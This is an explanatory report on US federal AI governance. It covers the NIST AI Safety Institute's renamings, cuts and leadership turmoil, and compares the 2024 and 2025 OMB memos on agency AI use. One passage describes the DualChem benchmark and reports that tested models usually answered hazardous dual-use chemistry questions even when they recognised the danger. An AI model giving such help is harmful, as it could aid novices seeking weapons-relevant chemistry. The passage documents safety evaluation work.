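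The Trump administration took up a version of this argument a year later. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that Biden's officials had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he wanted NIST to go "back to basics." It would work out what a good evaluation looks like and how to measure the results, and industry would then run the evaluations.

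Kratsios had a point that agreeing on a method should come before testing. If two laboratories ask different questions and score the answers differently, nobody can compare their results, so a shared method is useful even to people who want the government to do the testing. However, his complaint that the institute had been running evaluations of "x-risk" (existential risk, or threats to humanity as a whole) exaggerates how speculative its work was. Its draft advice of July 2024 dealt with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fake images and recordings. The day before Kratsios spoke, the White House had also published an AI Action Plan recommending that the institute's successor build evaluations for national security.

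### Layoffs and a new name

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). That was under one percent of NIST's 3,400 staff. The revocation removed the policy behind the institute but did not abolish it, and Congress had not passed a law to protect it. Kelly announced her departure in early February.

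On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, around one in seven. The planned cuts targeted employees still on probation, usually those in their first year. Meyer explained that the institute was at particular risk because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, said the savings would be trivial and the country would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China."

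A week later the institute's employees were still waiting to learn whether they would lose their jobs, and Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) found that even bipartisan AI goals had stalled in Congress. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and promised a "light-touch" approach based on standards.

The institute survived, but Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* (Smith, 2025) reported that he said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. His complaint was odd because the institute's standards were all voluntary.

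Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025), Paulo Carvao of Harvard saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie thought the core mission had continued under a new name. The center's list of tasks supports MacKenzie, since its staff would still write guidance, develop voluntary standards with industry and evaluate models for national security risks, including models from foreign adversaries.

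### The center in late 2026

The center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in fall 2026, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence." Its current work includes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the company Scale AI, which released the set in October. The two had been partners since February 2025, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

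Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure may produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts chose the questions, and Scale keeps them private so developers cannot train models on the answers. The aim is to measure how much a model could help a novice and whether its safeguards work.

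Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on the questions. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Researchers found no sign that models refused more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, though they had expected this. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. This is worrying, but outsiders cannot easily check the result while the questions are private. Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

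DualChem also shows why Kratsios's division of labor is hard to maintain. Researchers have to try a test on real models to know whether it is any good, and doing so produces the kind of safety results that Kratsios wanted to leave to industry.

The center does this work on very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the amount Kaushik estimated in 2023 would be needed just to set up the institute. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but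 withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The authorization would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the center's budget each year.

Leadership has been as unsteady as funding. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

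The White House has become more involved in the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in the spring to help manage the center, and that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

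By August members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold results that embarrass AI companies. Others think a closer connection to Trump could bring the center more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders cannot check unpublished findings.

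McBride's warning about political pressure seems more justified after these events, although he feared lobbying mainly from outside the government, and this pressure comes from the president's own staff. The groups that signed the July 2024 letter also have a stronger case now, because a center that exists only by a secretary's decision is easy to rename or reorganize. A law would make that harder, but it would not by itself stop the White House from pressuring the staff.

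The administration still prefers voluntary testing, but has made it hard for the public to see how it works. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), officials finished a framework for testing the most powerful models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. That month Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to apply.

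## How should agencies use AI themselves?

The order also covered the government's own use of AI. The two officials Chatterjee interviewed for Politico's podcast, Hysen of Homeland Security and Plumb of the Pentagon, both wanted their departments to use more of it. In its introduction to Hysen's episode, Politico described his department's work as ranging from policing the southern border to processing visas and investigating child sexual abuse online. Politico released the 22-minute interview with Plumb on September 30, 2024.

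Hysen (2023) told Mace's House subcommittee that Homeland Security deals with more people every day than any other federal agency. Even an AI system with a low error rate could therefore make many mistakes there. MeriTalk reported that at a conference in March 2024, he said he wanted the department to be a national leader in AI, for companies as well as other agencies. The department had created his post and adopted AI policies months before Biden signed the order. FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS* reported that, in the same talk, Hysen called transparency "critical to get right," especially in law enforcement and national security, but expected friction in parts of the department that do not usually work in the open.

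Less than two months into her job, Plumb told Breaking Defense (2024) that the Pentagon would make more announcements about tactical and business systems by fall. It had recently made announcements about the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data. In July she said that private companies were leading AI development, often for commercial uses, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Pentagon's main problem was therefore how to buy and test systems that others had built.

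### What the 2024 memo required

OMB published draft rules two days after Biden signed the order and took public comments for about five weeks, as OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) recounts. OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued the final version, memo M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. It gave agencies these deadlines:

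- May 27, 2024: name a chief AI officer. Agencies could pick an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI.
- September 24, 2024: publish a plan for following the memo, or state that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to.
- December 1, 2024: apply a set of safeguards to any AI that affects people's safety or rights, or stop using it.

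Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. From 2024, the inventory had to show which uses affected safety or rights and how the agency was managing the risks. The Pentagon had to publish totals but did not have to list individual uses.

The safeguards applied when an AI system's output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action that affected safety or rights. Agencies had to presume that a system met this test if it was used for certain purposes. The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, counted 28 such purposes. Only an agency's chief AI officer could override the presumption, after a written risk assessment of the particular system. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

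An agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for up to one extra year. Its chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard that would make people less safe overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The second ground was broad, and the officer who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The main check on waivers was that agencies had to report each one to OMB and publish a summary with their reasons.

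The memo did not cover AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command systems. The safeguards did not bind the intelligence agencies either. So the memo applied to Plumb's business systems but to few of the systems meant for the battlefield.

### An example: face matching at an airport

Suppose Homeland Security wants cameras at an airport checkpoint to compare travelers' faces with the photos on their identity documents. Software that has learned to match faces counts as AI, and a passenger checkpoint is probably not a national security system, so the memo would apply. The department would ask whether the match was a principal basis for what happened to the traveler. It would be if an officer sent someone for questioning because the match failed. The department could argue otherwise if an officer checked every document by eye and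 ignored the software's result.

If the safeguards applied, the department would have to assess the system's expected benefit, such as shorter lines, along with its risks and the quality of the data, before using it. The department would test the cameras in conditions like a real checkpoint's, and someone who had not helped develop the system would review the results. The memo told agencies to use AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

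Because face matching can affect rights, the department would also have to compare the results for different demographic groups. If the software wrongly rejected 10 out of 10,000 travelers in one group and 100 out of 10,000 in another, it would judge 99.45 percent of the 20,000 travelers correctly, but people in the second group would be ten times as likely to face questioning by mistake. If the department could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the software for decisions.

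The department would have to notify travelers of the cameras and give anyone the software rejected a way to have a person reconsider. Where practicable, travelers could opt out and have an officer check their documents instead. The department would not have to offer the opt-out if it used the software solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes, and its chief AI officer could waive the opt-out if offering it caused "undue hardship." Once the cameras were running, the department would have to monitor them and review the system at least once a year.

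### Faster adoption or stronger protection

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer under Trump, argued bluntly for faster adoption of AI. In a White House statement (2025), he said agencies were falling further behind, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Delay hurts people waiting for a benefit or a visa when a faster system is stuck in review. But an agency needs some of that review to find out whether the new system is better than the old one.

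Barbaccia's complaint has some independent support. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could find AI guidance hard to follow when it was added to existing purchasing rules. They had particular trouble working out when in a purchase to assess the risks. That is a good reason to clarify the rules, but not necessarily to reduce safeguards.

Rights groups had wanted the AI Bill of Rights to bind the government, and the memo required much of what they wanted, including notice, human review and tests for discrimination. The Center for American Progress also argued that the government should not fund projects that could worsen AI's harms, but the memo only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting conditions for grants. City police could therefore have used federal grants to buy face-matching software without meeting the safeguards.

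Federal unions had a further interest because agencies can use AI in decisions on hiring, pay and discipline. The memo suggested that agencies consult unions about systems that affected their members, and noted the agencies' duty to bargain collectively where it applied.

### Did agencies meet their deadlines?

Some experts doubted that agencies could do what Biden asked. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Politico that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also spoke to Politico, and ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023) quotes him as seeing "a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO." Neither page names the reporter, so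 these interviews may not have been Chatterjee's. Ho also called the order "a very important advance" in Scientific American.

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due that year, more than 100 in all. They had also hired more than 250 AI specialists. Over 30 people had joined a new AI Corps at Homeland Security.

Stanford HAI, Ho's institute, had set up a public tracker to follow the order, building on a December 2022 tracker that covered three earlier AI orders and laws. The researchers saw more agencies meet their obligations after the first tracker put public pressure on them, which suggests that outside checks do some good. Anyone could confirm that OMB's memo came out on the day it was due. But developers' answers to Commerce were confidential, and the White House announced, without giving a date, that Commerce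 had submitted its final report on AI-generated content. The claim of a perfect record is plausible for the published work, but for the rest it depends on the government's word.

The White House was also counting completed tasks rather than results. OMB completed its task by issuing the memo, but agencies did not have to apply the safeguards until December 1, a month after the anniversary. The administration could therefore announce complete success before the memo required any agency to test its systems.

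In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that some inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations, and the other 16 had not carried out theirs.

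Those recommendations dealt largely with older laws and orders, so they do not disprove the White House's claim. Some agencies also had an excuse in 2023, because OMB had not yet issued the guidance they were supposed to plan for. But at the auditors' July 2025 count, more than a year after OMB issued its memo, most of the recommendations were still open. Ho's doubt was largely justified, because agencies could produce documents for a White House deadline and still neglect duties nobody was pressing them to meet.

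### What Trump's memo changed

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by Young's successor, Russell Vought (2025), replaced the 2024 memo on April 3, 2025. A second memo replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI, and the National Law Review noted the new memo's strong preference for American products. Vought merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI," and kept more of Young's system than one might expect from his attacks on bureaucracy.

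| | Young's memo, 2024 | Vought's memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required | Required, with a lower minimum rank at small agencies |
| Yearly public inventory | Required | Required |
| Who may decide that a listed use is not risky | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
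| Comparison of results across demographic groups | Required for AI that affects rights | No specific requirement |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required for AI that affects rights | No specific requirement |
| Human review of a decision | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out | Where practicable, for AI that affects rights | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Small pilots with real users | No general exemption | Exempt, if the chief AI officer certifies them |
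| Waivers | Allowed, with public summaries | Allowed, with public summaries |
| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

At the airport, the department would still have to test its cameras, consider how to prevent unlawful discrimination, and watch for civil rights violations once the cameras were in use. But it would not specifically have to compare error rates between groups, so it might never discover that one group was ten times as likely to face a false rejection. Travelers would lose the general right to choose an officer instead of the cameras. If the cameras searched for a face among many stored photos, the department would have to presume that the system was high-impact. Checking a face against the traveler's own document might fall outside that presumption, and officials would then have to apply the general definition of high-impact.

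Vought also removed unions from the list of groups that agencies might consult. Agencies still had to give the public a way to comment where appropriate, but they no longer had to seek out the communities a system affected.

The new memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document their safeguards. Young's safeguards had been mandatory for only about four months when Vought withdrew them, and agencies with extensions had not yet had to comply.

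Agencies still faced AI paperwork under Trump. The Government Accountability Office counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach in July 2025, although many applied only to particular bodies such as OMB. Trump added some of them himself, including a July 2025 order requiring the AI models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios reported that later federal guidance told agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Agencies can still test a model without seeing its weights by asking it questions and studying the answers, a method that both OMB memos recommend.

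### Agency practice in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists compared the two memos in 2026 and found similar elements in both, but judged Vought's more flexible and more dependent on the agencies. The quality of each agency's staff therefore matters more. Biden's hiring drive had brought in specialists, but the Pentagon later lost technologists in the exodus that Chatterjee covered.

Homeland Security still has the problem with openness Hysen described. 404 Media's *DHS' Secretive 'Predictive Policing' Unit Pulling People Over* reported in 2026 that department units were analyzing Americans' financial data and having local police stop drivers. If the units use AI to choose whom to stop, Vought's memo presumes that it is high-impact, because its list of high-impact uses includes crime forecasts and risk assessments of individuals. The memo does not cover software that only follows rules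 written by people, though a driver stopped because of such software would have just as much reason to want an explanation.

The military exemption has become more important too. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (March 2026) discussed what their podcast called America's first full-scale AI war, in Iran. Key details remained hidden from the public, including which military decisions the Pentagon was automating. The Pentagon was also already testing fully autonomous weapons. It has its own directive on such weapons, but neither OMB memo required it to disclose which AI systems it was using in the war.
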